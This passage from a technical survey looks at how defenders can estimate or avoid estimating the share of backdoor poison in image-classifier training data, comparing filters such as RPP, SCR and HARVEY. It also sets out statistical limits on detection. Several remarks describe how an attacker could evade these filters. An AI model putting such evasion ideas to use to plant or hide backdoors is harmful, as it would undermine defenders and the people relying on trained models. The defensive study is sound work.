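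The two questions are a more basic problem for a defender. With an answer of 1% to the first, the method gives a 99% probability that a class contains anomalies, whatever its data look like. For CIFAR-10 with one poisoned class, that would be wrong for nine of the ten classes. The answer to the second leaves only a 1% probability for rates above 15%, and the method also ignores any set of components expected to hold 25% or more of the data. If an attacker poisoned a third of the class, the true rate would be outside the range the method can report. A defender could give different answers, but choosing them requires some of the knowledge the method is supposed to supply.

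The detectors look for anything unusual, so rare clean subgroups raise the estimate. An attacker could lower it by making poisoned examples look ordinary to most of the detectors.

### A lower bound from clean examples

A clean reference set lets the defender compare the suspect class directly with clean data. In the mixture F = (1−ε)D + εW, the poison can add to any region of the data but cannot take anything away. For every set S of possible examples, it follows that

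F(S) ≥ (1−ε)D(S)

where F(S) and D(S) are the shares of the suspect class and of clean data that fall in S. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the rate for each S, and the best bound comes from the set with the smallest ratio:

ε ≥ 1 − inf_S F(S)/D(S)

where inf is the smallest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. In other words, the defender looks for the kind of clean example that is most under-represented in the suspect class. Suppose 80% of clean deer images have low outlier scores, and the share in the suspect class is only 78.1%. The ratio is 0.976, so at least 2.4% of the class is poison.

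To see when the bound equals the true rate, divide the mixture formula by D(S):

F(S)/D(S) = (1−ε) + εW(S)/D(S)

The bound equals the true rate if the defender can find kinds of clean example that the poison almost never resembles, making W(S)/D(S) as close to zero as desired. If the poison resembles every kind of clean example to some extent, the bound is too low. For instance, if W(S) is at least half of D(S) for every S, the bound is at most half the true rate. If the poison has exactly the same distribution as the clean data, the bound is zero.

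By contrast, natural subgroups missing from the reference set raise the estimate. If 5% of genuine deer images belong to a subgroup that the reference set neither includes nor resembles, the bound on contamination will be 5% even with no poison.

Limited data also push the bound up. *Contamination Estimation via Convex Relaxations* (Malloy, Alfeld and Barford, 2015) studies the bound for data in a fixed number of categories, where it is the largest value of 1 − F(i)/D(i) over the categories i. Taking the largest value favors categories that are small by chance. If 5,000 clean images fall into ten equally likely categories, the smallest category will typically be about 6.5% below its expected size, and the formula will give a contamination rate of about 6.5%.

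To avoid this, Malloy and colleagues look for the smallest share of the data that the defender would have to discard before the rest passed a statistical test of fit to the clean distribution. They show how to compute a lower bound on this share, which approaches the formula above as the data grow. For a single class, however, the bound is very conservative. With 5,125 images, ten equally likely categories and a 5% significance level, it stays at zero until poison makes up about 9.6% of the class, even if all the poison falls into one category, so it would miss the 125 altered trucks.

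Machine-learning researchers call this task mixture proportion estimation. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, note that most existing methods assume irreducibility, meaning that the unknown distribution contains no share of the known one. They add that this assumption can fail in practice and is hard to check. Here, irreducibility means that W cannot be a mixture that includes D, which is the condition for the lower bound to be exact.

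Hirose and colleagues replace it with an assumption about independence. For a trial rate e, a defender could subtract the corresponding amount of clean data from the suspect class, leaving

(F − (1−e)D)/e

At the true rate, the remainder is only W. If two measurements are independent among the poisoned examples, their covariance in the remainder is zero at that rate, so the defender can search for a rate that makes it zero. There can be two such rates, and the defender may then need a second pair of measurements to choose between them. The paper's variance formula implies that the typical error stays about the same size as the rate falls, so the error matters most when poison is rare.

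This works even if the poison overlaps with every kind of clean example, but it depends on a property of data that the attacker chooses. An attacker can bias the estimate by making the measurements correlated. A subgroup missing from the reference set would also stay in the remainder and distort the covariance.

*Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) instead restricts the form of the ratio between the two distributions, and notes that some earlier methods assume the mixture proportion is known. Such restrictions may suit naturally occurring data, but an attacker has no reason to craft poison that satisfies them.

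### Correcting a flagged share

The defender can also start from a detector that makes known errors. Let q be the share of a class that the detector flags, TPR the share of poisoned examples it flags (the true positive rate), and FPR the share of clean examples it flags (the false positive rate). The flagged examples are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

q = ε·TPR + (1−ε)·FPR

Solving for the rate gives

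ε = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Suppose the detector flags 6% of the class, with an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 90%. The estimated rate is 0.01/0.85, or 1.2%, much less than the 6% flagged. The next table shows how the estimate changes if the defender has the error rates slightly wrong.

| FPR | TPR | Estimated poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 90% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 6% | 90% | 0% |
| 5% | 80% | 1.3% |

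When poison is rare, most flagged examples are false alarms, so the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how well the defender knows the FPR. An error of one percentage point in the FPR can double the estimate or reduce it to zero, while an error of ten points in the TPR has little effect on it.

Poison can change the FPR by changing the model that the detector uses. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the FPR was 2.7% without an attack and 4.9% with 800 poisoned images. With those images present, the method flagged 8.3% of the data, although the dataset's true poison rate was 3.8%. A defender who corrected the flagged share using the FPR from clean data would estimate 6.3%, which is closer but still far too high.

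The error rates also vary between attacks. *RPP* (2026) reports that activation clustering found 97.8% of the poison and flagged 2.8% of clean examples against BadNets, a simple attack with a fixed trigger. Against a subtler attack called Narcissus, it found only 9.3% of the poison and flagged 26.7% of clean examples. If a defender measured the error rates on BadNets and then faced Narcissus at a true poison rate of 2.4%, the detector would flag about 26% of the class, and the correction would give an estimate of about 25%.

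To get a more relevant FPR, the defender can run clean reference images from the suspect class through the same trained network and apply the same rule for flagging. Any subgroup missing from those images will still bias the result. The TPR is harder to measure because the defender has no sample of the attacker's poison. Setting it to 100% gives

(q − FPR)/(1 − FPR)

which is the lower bound from the previous method, with the unflagged examples as the set S. In the example above it gives 1.05%, close to the 1.2% from the full correction. An attacker who evades the detector can lower this figure but cannot make it an overestimate if the FPR is right.

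Measuring the FPR accurately takes many clean images. With 100 reference images and a true FPR of 5%, the measured value would typically be off by about two percentage points, nearly as much as the poison rate in the deer example. To reduce the typical error to half a point, the defender would need about 1,900 trusted images of deer.

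## Filtering without choosing one rate

Because estimates of the poison rate are unreliable when poison is rare, some methods avoid choosing a single rate. They still require the defender to know something else, such as how much clean data vary or what clean examples look like.

### Comparing answers from many rates

Jain and colleagues run the same robust estimator many times, assuming a different rate β each time, and then choose among the answers. They rely on the usual guarantee that the answer x_β lies within a known distance f(β) of the true value x if β is at least the true rate ε. Since f grows with β, the best choice would be β = ε.

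The defender doesn't know ε, but can check whether the answers agree. If two assumed rates β and β′ are both high enough, both answers lie near x, so they are at most f(β) + f(β′) apart. The method picks the smallest rate, β̂, whose answer is this close to the answer from every larger rate:

d(x_β, x_β̂) ≤ f(β) + f(β̂) for every β ≥ β̂

where d is the distance between two answers. This is a form of Lepski's method, a general statistical technique for choosing a setting by comparing the results it produces.

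Suppose the defender is estimating a single number, f(β) is 2β, and four runs give the answers below.

| Assumed rate β | Answer | f(β) | Comparison with higher rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | None to compare |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.35 from the answer at 0.4 (limit 1.2) |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.55 from the answer at 0.4 (limit 1.0); 0.2 from the answer at 0.2 (limit 0.6) |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.05 from the answer at 0.1 (limit 0.3) |

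The answer at 0.05 is too far from the answer at 0.1, so the method selects 0.1 and returns 0.15.

The selected answer is never more than 3f(ε) from the truth, even though the defender doesn't know ε. Suppose first that ε is one of the rates tried:

1. Every β from ε upwards gives an answer within f(β) of x. By the triangle inequality, x_β and x_ε are at most f(β) + f(ε) apart, so ε passes the test.
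2. Since β̂ is the smallest rate that passes, β̂ ≤ ε.
3. β̂ passed its own comparison with ε, so x_β̂ and x_ε are at most f(β̂) + f(ε) apart, which is no more than 2f(ε). Since x_ε is within f(ε) of x, the selected answer is within 3f(ε) of x.

In practice ε will fall between two of the rates. Jain and colleagues therefore use a geometric grid, which starts at the highest rate the estimator can handle and divides by a fixed factor θ at each step. Unless ε is below the lowest rate on the grid, some rate on the grid is between ε and θε, so the error is at most 3f(θε). Covering rates from 50% down to 0.1% takes 67 runs with θ = 1.1, or 10 runs with θ = 2.

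A variant reduces the factor from 3 to 2. It draws a ball of radius f(β) around each answer and finds the smallest rate for which its ball and the balls for all larger rates share a common point. In the example, the intervals for the three highest rates overlap between −0.05 and 0.35, and the variant can return any number in that range. Finding a common point can be hard when the answers have many dimensions, whereas the simpler method only needs the distances between pairs of answers.

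No method of choosing from the answers can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose a low rate gives the answer 1.01 with a guaranteed error of at most 0.01, while a high rate gives the answer 0 with a guaranteed error of at most 1. The true value could be 1, with both answers valid, or −1, with only the second valid. To achieve a factor c, the defender's choice must lie within 0.01c of 1 and within c of −1. Those two points are 2 apart, so c must be at least 2/1.01, or about 1.98. Reducing the 0.01 toward zero brings this lower bound as close to 2 as desired.

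### Why the selected rate is not a removal budget

This method estimates a mean or a covariance. SPECTRE, for example, could use it to estimate the clean mean and covariance before whitening. SPECTRE would still need a way to set how many examples to delete, and the selected β̂ is not a good basis for setting that number.

The selected rate gives only a lower bound on the poison rate. In the example, all four answers would have agreed if the true rate were 0.05 or less, so it must be higher. But it could be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, because an answer from too low a rate can agree with the others by chance. Poison that barely moves the mean produces agreement at every rate on the grid, just as clean data do. In that case, if the lowest rate on the grid were 0.1%, a filter that deleted 1.5β̂n examples would remove eight images from a class of 5,500, however many were poisoned.

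The defender also has to know f, including its constants, which theorems often leave unspecified. If the defender in the example had used f(β) = β/2, the method would have selected 0.4. With f(β) = 10β, it would have selected 0.05 and returned 1.2, which the correct f rules out.

Often f also depends on an unknown feature of the data. Jain and colleagues handle this for random graphs, where the error depends on the probability that two points are connected. They run the estimator once at the highest rate to get a rough value for that probability, then use that value to calculate f. No such method exists for estimating a mean when both the poison rate and the spread of the clean data are unknown.

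### Stopping at a known variance

A defender who knows the spread of the clean data can use it in place of the poison rate ε. For a list of numbers with known clean variance σ², Jain and colleagues describe a procedure that deletes the number farthest from the mean, recalculates the mean, and repeats until the average squared distance from the mean is no more than a constant times σ². The error in the final mean is proportional to σ√ε, which matches trimming with the correct rate up to a constant factor.

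Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli (2020), in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization*, extend this idea to many dimensions. They look for the smallest set of points to delete so that the rest satisfy

λ_max( Σ (yᵢ − x)(yᵢ − x)ᵀ ) ≤ c²nσ²

The sum runs over the remaining points yᵢ, x is the estimated mean, n is the original number of points, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, which measures the spread in the most variable direction. The constant c² must be at least 1.5. The "ℓ0" in the title refers to the number of deleted points.

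The algorithm starts from the median of each coordinate. It finds the fewest points to delete around that centre, moves the centre to the mean of the rest, and repeats until the number of deletions stops falling. Finding the exact minimum is too slow, so Liu and colleagues allow partial deletions and minimise either their sum (the ℓ1 version) or the sum of their square roots (the ℓp version). The ℓp version makes more of the deletions exactly zero.

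The only setting that depends on the data is the variance bound. The theorem also involves an error tolerance, written η here to distinguish it from the poison rate. It allows for clean points that happen to lie very far out, and it bounds the error of the exact solution by

(4 + 3c)σ√(ε + η)

The amount of data required depends on η, which the user chooses, rather than on ε, as it does for SPECTRE's estimator. But with 20 dimensions and η = 0.1, the theorem still requires about 42 million examples, so it does not apply to a CIFAR-10 class, which has only 5,000.

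The experiments are more encouraging. In one test, Liu and colleagues placed two clusters of outliers about as far from the centre as the clean points, an arrangement that filters examining one direction at a time can struggle with. With 20% outliers, the ℓp version had an error of 0.009, compared with 0.089 for such a filter and 0.044 for a rival method that received the true rate and variance bound. They also averaged 140 photographs of faces, 40 of which were outliers because the face was upside down, smiling or turned. The error was 18 for the ℓp version, 228 for the filter and 667 for the plain average.

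However, a filter can estimate the mean well without removing the poison. Suppose the clean deer have variance σ² in every direction, the bound is 1.5σ², and 125 poisons lie 4.5σ from the centre of the clean images. The poison raises the variance in its direction by only 0.48σ², so the variance stays within the bound and the filter deletes nothing. The poison moves the mean by just 0.11σ, but all 125 poisons stay in the class, which is enough for the one-pixel attack to succeed 63% of the time.

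A tighter bound would catch more poison but could also remove clean images. For clean Gaussian data in one dimension, a bound 10% below the true variance deletes about 1.2% of the points, and a bound at half the true variance deletes about 12%. In a class of 5,000 images, that is about 60 and 620 deletions. Small errors in the bound therefore remove fairly few clean points in one dimension, but the procedure might delete more when it has to meet the bound in many dimensions at once.

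### Fixing the share of clean examples to lose

A defender with trusted clean examples can use them to set a score threshold that meets a chosen limit on false positives, then delete every training example beyond that threshold, so the number of deletions depends on the data. *RPP* does this with a score called randomized probability perturbation. The defender trains a preliminary network on the suspect data, adds random noise to an image, and measures the largest change in any predicted class probability. The score is the average of this change over three noisy copies. A trigger has a strong effect on the prediction, so a poisoned image should keep its prediction under noise and have a low score.

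The method sets the threshold with conformal calibration, which uses the ranks of the scores. Suppose the defender has 100 clean reference images and wants a false positive rate of 5%. The threshold is then the sixth-lowest reference score. The score of a new clean image from the same distribution is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the reference scores. Six of those positions are at or below the threshold, so the false positive rate is 5.9%. In general, the rate is at most the target plus 1/(n+1), where n is the number of reference images.

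This calculation doesn't require knowing the poison rate, the attack or the distribution of the scores. However, it gives the false positive rate averaged over possible reference sets. For a particular set of 100 images, the rate typically differs from that average by about 2.3 percentage points.

The defender loses clean images even if there is no poison. A false positive rate of 5% removes 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 clean images, or about 250 from each class. The spectral-signature filter would delete as many with an assumed bound of 167 poisons per class. A lower false positive rate requires more reference images. With 100, the strictest threshold is the lowest reference score. About 1% of clean images would score that low, so the defender would still lose about 500. Reducing the loss to 50 would take 999 reference images.

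The bound held on clean images set aside for testing, where the false positive rate was between 4.0% and 5.5% with 100 reference images. It did not hold in the main comparison, where the rate on CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes averaged 9.1% over ten attacks and reached 19.6% for one of them. At 9.1%, a defender would lose about 4,600 clean images.

One likely reason is that the preliminary network was trained on the images under inspection but not on the reference images. A network's predictions tend to be more confident on its training images, so noise changes those predictions less, and more of the clean training images fall below the threshold. The ranking argument then fails because the two sets of scores no longer follow the same distribution.

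### How RPP compares with other detectors

The paper compares RPP with 12 other detectors, and the table gives averages over the ten attacks for RPP and four of the others. TED follows how an input's representation changes from layer to layer, and IBD-PSC alters the network's parameters and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In the unequal dataset, one class is 100 times as large as each of the other nine, and the attacker targets the large class.

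| Detector | Equal classes: poison found | Equal classes: clean examples flagged | Unequal classes: poison found | Unequal classes: clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 65% | 8% | 24% | 8% |
| Activation clustering | 66% | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| TED | 91% | 10% | 60% | 19% |
| IBD-PSC | 91% | 10% | 63% | 19% |
| RPP | 95% | 9% | 71% | 13% |

RPP's lead over TED and IBD-PSC is small when the classes are equal in size. The lead is larger when they are unequal, but RPP then misses more than a quarter of the poison on average. An attacker who knows about RPP can make it miss more. With a weaker trigger and 10% of the dataset poisoned, RPP found 99.7% of the poison when the classes were equal but only 46.5% when the large class was 200 times the size of the others.

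The paper also describes RPP as certified. Its theorem guarantees that RPP detects a poisoned image if the trigger is at least a certain size. That size depends on the noise level, the threshold and the network's predictions. A defender could not check this condition in practice, because doing so requires knowing the trigger.

A more serious problem is that the proof derives a lower limit on how much noise changes the prediction. RPP flags an image when this change is very small, so a guarantee of detection needs an upper limit. The lower limit shows that a sufficiently small trigger will escape detection, but not that RPP will catch a large one. The evidence that RPP finds poison therefore comes from its experiments.

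### Removing what clean references can explain

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, assume that the defender does not know whether any poison is present, let alone how much. The defender needs 30 clean reference images for each class. The method, semantic counterfactual residualization, subtracts the part of each representation that clean images can explain:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the representations of all the images.
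2. For each image, find the weighted average of the clean references from its class that comes closest to its representation. The difference between the two is the residual.
3. In each class, fit two groups to the residuals, one centred on zero and the other shifted by some vector u.
4. Compare the length of u across classes, and flag a class if its value exceeds the median by more than ten times the median absolute deviation.
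5. In a flagged class, measure how far each residual extends in the direction of u, and delete the images that exceed a threshold set from the clean references.

The last step sets its threshold to target a false positive rate of 1%. With 30 references, the threshold lies about 2.5 standard deviations above their average score. The fit in the third step also estimates the shifted group's share of the class, but SCR doesn't use that estimate to decide how many images to delete.

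Yang and colleagues tested SCR against up to 12 attacks on three datasets. The next table shows the average results, and the results when they skipped the class test and applied the threshold to every class. The fourth column is an estimate that assumes SCR flagged only the target class.

| Dataset | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Share of the target class's clean images | Clean images removed without the class test |
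|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 2.0% | About 20% | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 0.4% | About 40% | 56% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.2% | About 45% | 63% |

After retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1% on every dataset. When the datasets contained no poison, SCR flagged no classes and deleted no data.

The false positive rates are low for the whole dataset, but one class loses a large share of its images. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, so removing 0.4% of the dataset can mean removing two fifths of the target class. Accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned images.

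The 1% target fails because SCR chooses the direction u to fit the images under inspection. Even in a clean class, SCR finds a direction in which those images happen to extend further than the references. The class test is therefore essential, because if it flagged a clean class by mistake, SCR could delete about half of its images.

Like SCAn's comparison, the class test relies on most classes being clean. Yang and colleagues considered only attacks with a single target. In their tests, poison made up at least 9% of the target class, so the results don't show whether SCR would detect the 2.4% in the deer example.

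Even so, the comparison with SPECTRE suggests that good references can help a filter more than knowing the true rate. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE both the target class and the exact number of poisons, and it found 86% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 66% on each of the other two datasets.

References can also help when poison outnumbers clean data. In one CIFAR-100 test, SCR found 99.4% of the poison even though it made up about 83% of the target class. The limit of one half applies to a defender who has only the mixture and no references to help identify which part of it is clean.

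Collecting the references could take a lot of work. Thirty images per class comes to 300 for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 30,000 for a dataset with a thousand classes. Detection got worse with very small reference sets, which cover too little of the variation within a class.

### Splitting the data repeatedly by loss

Some methods need neither a rate nor clean references. They rely on networks usually learning a trigger more easily than the ordinary features of an image. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, use this to train a network that is good at recognising poison and bad at everything else. Their method, HARVEY, works as follows:

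1. Train a network briefly on all the data, and treat the half with the lowest loss as suspect.
2. Train a new network on the suspect half, then train it to get the other half wrong.
3. Use this network to split the whole dataset again. Images with a low loss become the new suspects.
4. Continue training on the half of the suspects with the lowest loss, and repeat the process for 20 rounds.
5. Use the network from the first round, which still recognises some ordinary features, to rescue clean images from the final set of suspects.
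6. Delete the remaining suspects and train a final network on the rest.

The loss is C(1 − p), where C is a constant and p is the probability that the network gives to an image's own label. HARVEY splits the data at C/2, so it treats an image as suspect if p is above one half, which means the network gives that label more probability than all other labels combined. The number of suspect images can vary with the amount of poison.

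HARVEY still uses several fixed fractions. The first split always marks half the data as suspect, each later round trains on half of the suspects, and every class must keep at least 1% of its images in that training set. These fractions control how the network learns to recognise poison, so they affect the number of deletions only indirectly. An earlier method, DBD, fixes the final split at one half. On CIFAR-10 with the larger of two networks, DBD left an average attack success rate of 73%, compared with 0.9% for HARVEY.

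In those CIFAR-10 tests, HARVEY found 99.7% of the poison on average, but about a third of the images it deleted were clean. With 5,000 poisons, that means deleting about 7,500 images, or one and a half times the true number of poisons, of which about 2,500 are clean. When Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 20% of the dataset, the attack success rate stayed below 2%, but accuracy against two of the four attacks fell to about 90%, from more than 93% at a poison rate of 10%.

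HARVEY starts by treating half the data as suspect even when none of it is poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger report that accuracy on clean datasets fell by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, but they don't report how many images the method deleted.

HARVEY looks for images that are easy to learn, so unlike an outlier filter, it might delete very typical or repeated clean images and keep unusual ones. Zhao and Wressnegger tested this weakness by replacing some of the clean data with many copies of one clean image. HARVEY still kept the attack success rate below 3%, but it deleted more clean images, and accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%.

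Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, also train a network to specialise in the backdoor, but they start by picking out a small set of clean images instead of splitting the data in half. To find these images, they make small, deliberately chosen changes to each image, which affect predictions for clean images more than for poisoned ones. They train the network to forget the clean set and retrain it on the rest. The network should then misclassify clean images, so they keep the images it gets wrong and treat the others as poisoned. They later give the suspect images new labels and put them back into the training set, so a clean image wrongly identified as poison isn't necessarily lost.

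## What the data cannot reveal about the rate

Suppose 10% of the images in the deer class show deer in snow, and the network represents them differently from the rest. They could be an ordinary subgroup, in which case the poison rate is zero, or an attacker could have planted them to turn snow into a trigger, which would make the rate 10%. If the images are the same either way, no analysis of them can determine which rate is correct.

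Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, reduce the problem to zeros and ones. Write Bernoulli(p) for the distribution of a value that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Then

Bernoulli(0.1) = 0.9 Bernoulli(0) + 0.1 Bernoulli(1)

Suppose a tenth of the values in a dataset are ones and the rest are zeros. The data could be entirely clean, or the clean data could be all zeros, with 10% poison that is all ones. Both cases produce the same distribution, so collecting more data doesn't help distinguish them. A defender who considers both possible has to report a range for the clean share of ones that includes 0 and 0.1.

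Sometimes the data determine what the clean examples look like but not the poison rate. Suppose all 5,000 values are zeros and less than half are poison. Cho and colleagues' 95% interval for the share of ones among the clean values then runs only from 0 to 0.3%. But the poison rate could be anything below one half, because the attacker could have contributed any number of the zeros within that limit.

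### Two distributions that defeat every estimator

Jain and colleagues use a similar ambiguity to prove that a defender needs to know at least one of two values: the poison rate ε or the spread σ of the clean data. Either one is enough to estimate the clean mean with an error proportional to σ√ε.

Suppose an estimator needed neither σ nor ε and always had an error of at most Cσ√ε + s, where C is a constant and s is a small allowance. In the proof, this estimator receives data in which 90% of the values are 0 and 10% are 21 times s. The table shows two ways such data could arise.

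| | The values at 21s are poison | The values at 21s are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate ε | 10% | 0 |
| Clean standard deviation σ | 0 | 6.3s |
| Clean mean | 0 | 2.1s |
| Largest error allowed, Cσ√ε + s | s | s |
| Estimate must be | At most s | At least 1.1s |

Either σ or ε is zero in each column, so the term Cσ√ε is zero for any C. The data are the same in both cases, so the estimator must give the same answer. No number is both at most s and at least 1.1s, so no such estimator can exist. Making s larger doesn't help, because the distance between the two groups grows with s.

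A filter should delete a tenth of the data if the values at 21s are poison, and nothing if they are clean.

### Assumptions that break the tie

The proof allows the clean data to have any distribution, so a defender can avoid its conclusion by ruling some distributions out. If clean data are known to follow a single bell curve with a known spread, a separate group containing 10% of the values can't be clean. But poisoned values that fall within the curve remain hidden.

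A clean reference set would show whether real deer photographs include snow scenes. If a tenth of them do, 30 randomly chosen references would include none only 4% of the time. A smaller clean subgroup, with 2.4% of the class (the same share as the 125 altered trucks), would be absent from 30 references 48% of the time and from 100 references 9% of the time. If the references missed it, a defender could easily mistake it for poison.

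The defender could also assume that clean classes vary by similar amounts, as SCAn does. If no other class splits into two groups, the split in the deer class looks suspicious. With this assumption, the defender needs few or no trusted images of deer, but it fails if deer photographs are more varied than those in other classes. The defender can't use the images in the deer class to confirm the assumption, because they are what the defender is trying to explain.

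### Backdoors as natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that triggers can be indistinguishable from ordinary features of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these photographs became more likely to label other images as cats when those images contained a hat. The altered photographs were fairly realistic and had correct labels, so it is unclear why a filter should flag them and keep real photographs of cats in hats.

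An attacker may not need to change the training data. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs can label an image "tennis ball" after someone adds a small tennis ball to it. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which adding antlers to images of other classes made a network more likely to classify them as deer.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) had already reported that such natural backdoors are common. In normally trained networks, including language models, it found counterparts to most kinds of backdoor that attackers plant. A network can therefore have a trigger for an attacker to exploit even when the poison rate is zero.

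Many real attacks may look nothing like a natural feature, but recognising them takes knowledge from outside the training set. People can see that a truck labelled "deer" is wrong because they already know what trucks and deer look like. That knowledge doesn't help with the hats, where the labels are right.

Filters often work, but only when their assumptions about the data or the attack hold. Outlier filters, for example, depend on poisoned and clean representations being separable. Other defences depend on the trigger being small or on the poison not improving accuracy on clean images. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence relies on can try to violate it.

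Khaddaj and colleagues look for an assumption that is harder to break without weakening the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be a network's average output on examples with some feature, after training on data that contain exactly k other examples with it. The output here measures how strongly the network favours each example's own label. The strength of the feature is

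g(k+1) − g(k)

which is the effect of adding one more example. If a natural feature with equally many examples were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have reason to worry about it first.

They tested the idea in eight settings on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data. Networks retrained without the highest-scoring examples classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly in every setting, compared with as low as 11% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

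The method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature among those with the same number of examples, so finding it still requires knowing how many examples are poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues tried several values for this number and combined the results. They then deleted a fixed 10% of the data, or 20% in one setting that they knew had more poison.

The assumption at first failed in that setting. Half of the dataset still contained so many poisons that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. A poisoned example scored higher than a clean one only 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised this to 99%. But the fault was found by checking the scores against the true list of poisons, which a defender doesn't have.

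### How little poison a test can detect

Chance variation can hide a small amount of poison even from a defender who knows the exact distribution of clean data. In the simplest model, each example has one score. Clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoned scores follow the same distribution shifted up by μ. The defender wants to know whether any of the n scores are poisoned and, if so, which ones.

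Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, give the smallest shift that a test can detect, a result they credit to the statistician Yuri Ingster. They write the poison rate and the shift as

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r log n)

where log is the natural logarithm, β measures how rare the poison is, and r measures how far it lies from the clean data. For β between ½ and 1, detection is possible when r is above

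- β − ½, if β is at most ¾
- (1 − √(1−β))², if β is greater than ¾

As n grows, the best test's combined probability of a false alarm and a miss tends to 0 above this boundary and to 1 below it.

Identifying individual poisons takes a larger shift. If the defender sets a cutoff at μ, half of the poisons lie above it, which is about n^(1−β) examples if constants are ignored. The number of clean examples above it is about n^(1−r). The poisons outnumber the clean examples only when r is greater than β, or equivalently when

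μ > √(2 log(1/ε))

The next table applies both formulas to a class with 5,000 clean images.

| Poisons | Shift needed to detect them | Shift needed to identify them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.33σ | 3.72σ |
| 15 | 1.76σ | 3.41σ |
| 25 | 1.44σ | 3.26σ |
| 50 | 0.84σ | 3.04σ |

Between the two shifts, a defender can show that the class is poisoned but can't pick out most of the poison. If 25 poisons have a shift of 2.5σ, about 7 clean images and 8 poisons will score above 3σ. A clean class has that many images above 3σ only about 1% of the time, so the excess is good evidence of poison. But nearly half of the high-scoring images are clean, and the other 17 poisons score below 3σ. To remove 90% of the poison, the defender would have to delete everything above about 1.2σ, including about 560 clean images.

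A larger dataset with the same poison rate makes detection easier but not identification. With 100 poisons among 20,100 images, the shift needed for detection falls from 1.44σ to 0.84σ, while the shift needed for identification stays at 3.26σ.

The defender doesn't need to know the rate or the shift to run such a test. Higher criticism, the method that Donoho and Jin study, tries many cutoffs and computes for each one

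√n (q − a) / √(a(1−a))

where a is the share of clean data expected above the cutoff and q is the share of the class actually found there. The test uses the largest value. It detects poison everywhere above the boundary, just like the best test designed for a known rate and shift.

However, the boundary applies as n grows without limit, and it is too optimistic for a single class. With 25 poisons at the detection limit of 1.44σ, the most informative cutoff is twice the shift, or 2.88σ. About 10 clean images and 2 poisons would score above it, but the number of clean images above it typically varies by 3, so the poisons would be undetectable. Donoho and Jin note that the sample needed near the boundary can be enormous. In one of their calculations, with 100,000 shifted values among ten billion, the mixture was on the detectable side of the boundary, but the expected signal was still below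 the critical value.

The model also gives the defender two large advantages. First, it has one score per example. A defender with thousands of activations must find the direction in which the poison lies, and searching many directions turns up chance groupings. Second, the model assumes that the clean distribution is known. A defender who wrongly assumes a normal distribution could mistake 25 unusual deer for poisons. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the boundary well beyond normal data, but *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) notes that this extension still requires a known clean distribution.

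### How an unknown rate widens confidence intervals

Not knowing the rate does little harm to a single best estimate of the clean mean. Comparing answers from many assumed rates increases the error by only a constant factor, and the median can be computed without a rate. The defender will find it harder to tell how far off the estimate might be, because the error depends on the unknown rate.

Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, work out the cost for normal data with known spread σ. They look for the shortest interval that contains the clean mean with a chosen probability, whatever the poison looks like. If the defender knows the rate, the best possible length is of the order of

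σ(1/√n + ε)

If the defender knows only that the rate is at most 5%, it is of the order of

σ(1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε))

The formulas 1/√n and 1/√log n both leave out constants. The defender needs four times as many examples to halve the first, but has to raise the number of examples to the fourth power to halve the second, which would take 5,000 examples to about 600 trillion. This applies even if the data are clean, because the interval has to allow for poison that might have been there.

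The proof constructs poison that disguises a shift in the clean mean. Take σ = 1, let φ(x) be the standard normal density, and suppose that the data look clean with mean 0. The attacker wants the same data to be consistent with a clean mean of r and 5% poison. The poison then has to supply the difference between the two curves, so its density must be

20φ(x) − 19φ(x−r)

For any r above zero, this formula becomes negative far out in the right tail, where the shifted curve is higher than the one it has to match. A density can't be negative, so the attacker can't match the curve exactly. But if r is small enough, the formula is negative only where a sample of n values is unlikely to reach. The attacker can cut off the tail there, and the defender will almost never see the difference. The largest of n normal values grows roughly like √(2 log n), and the largest r that the attacker can hide shrinks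 like 1/√log n.

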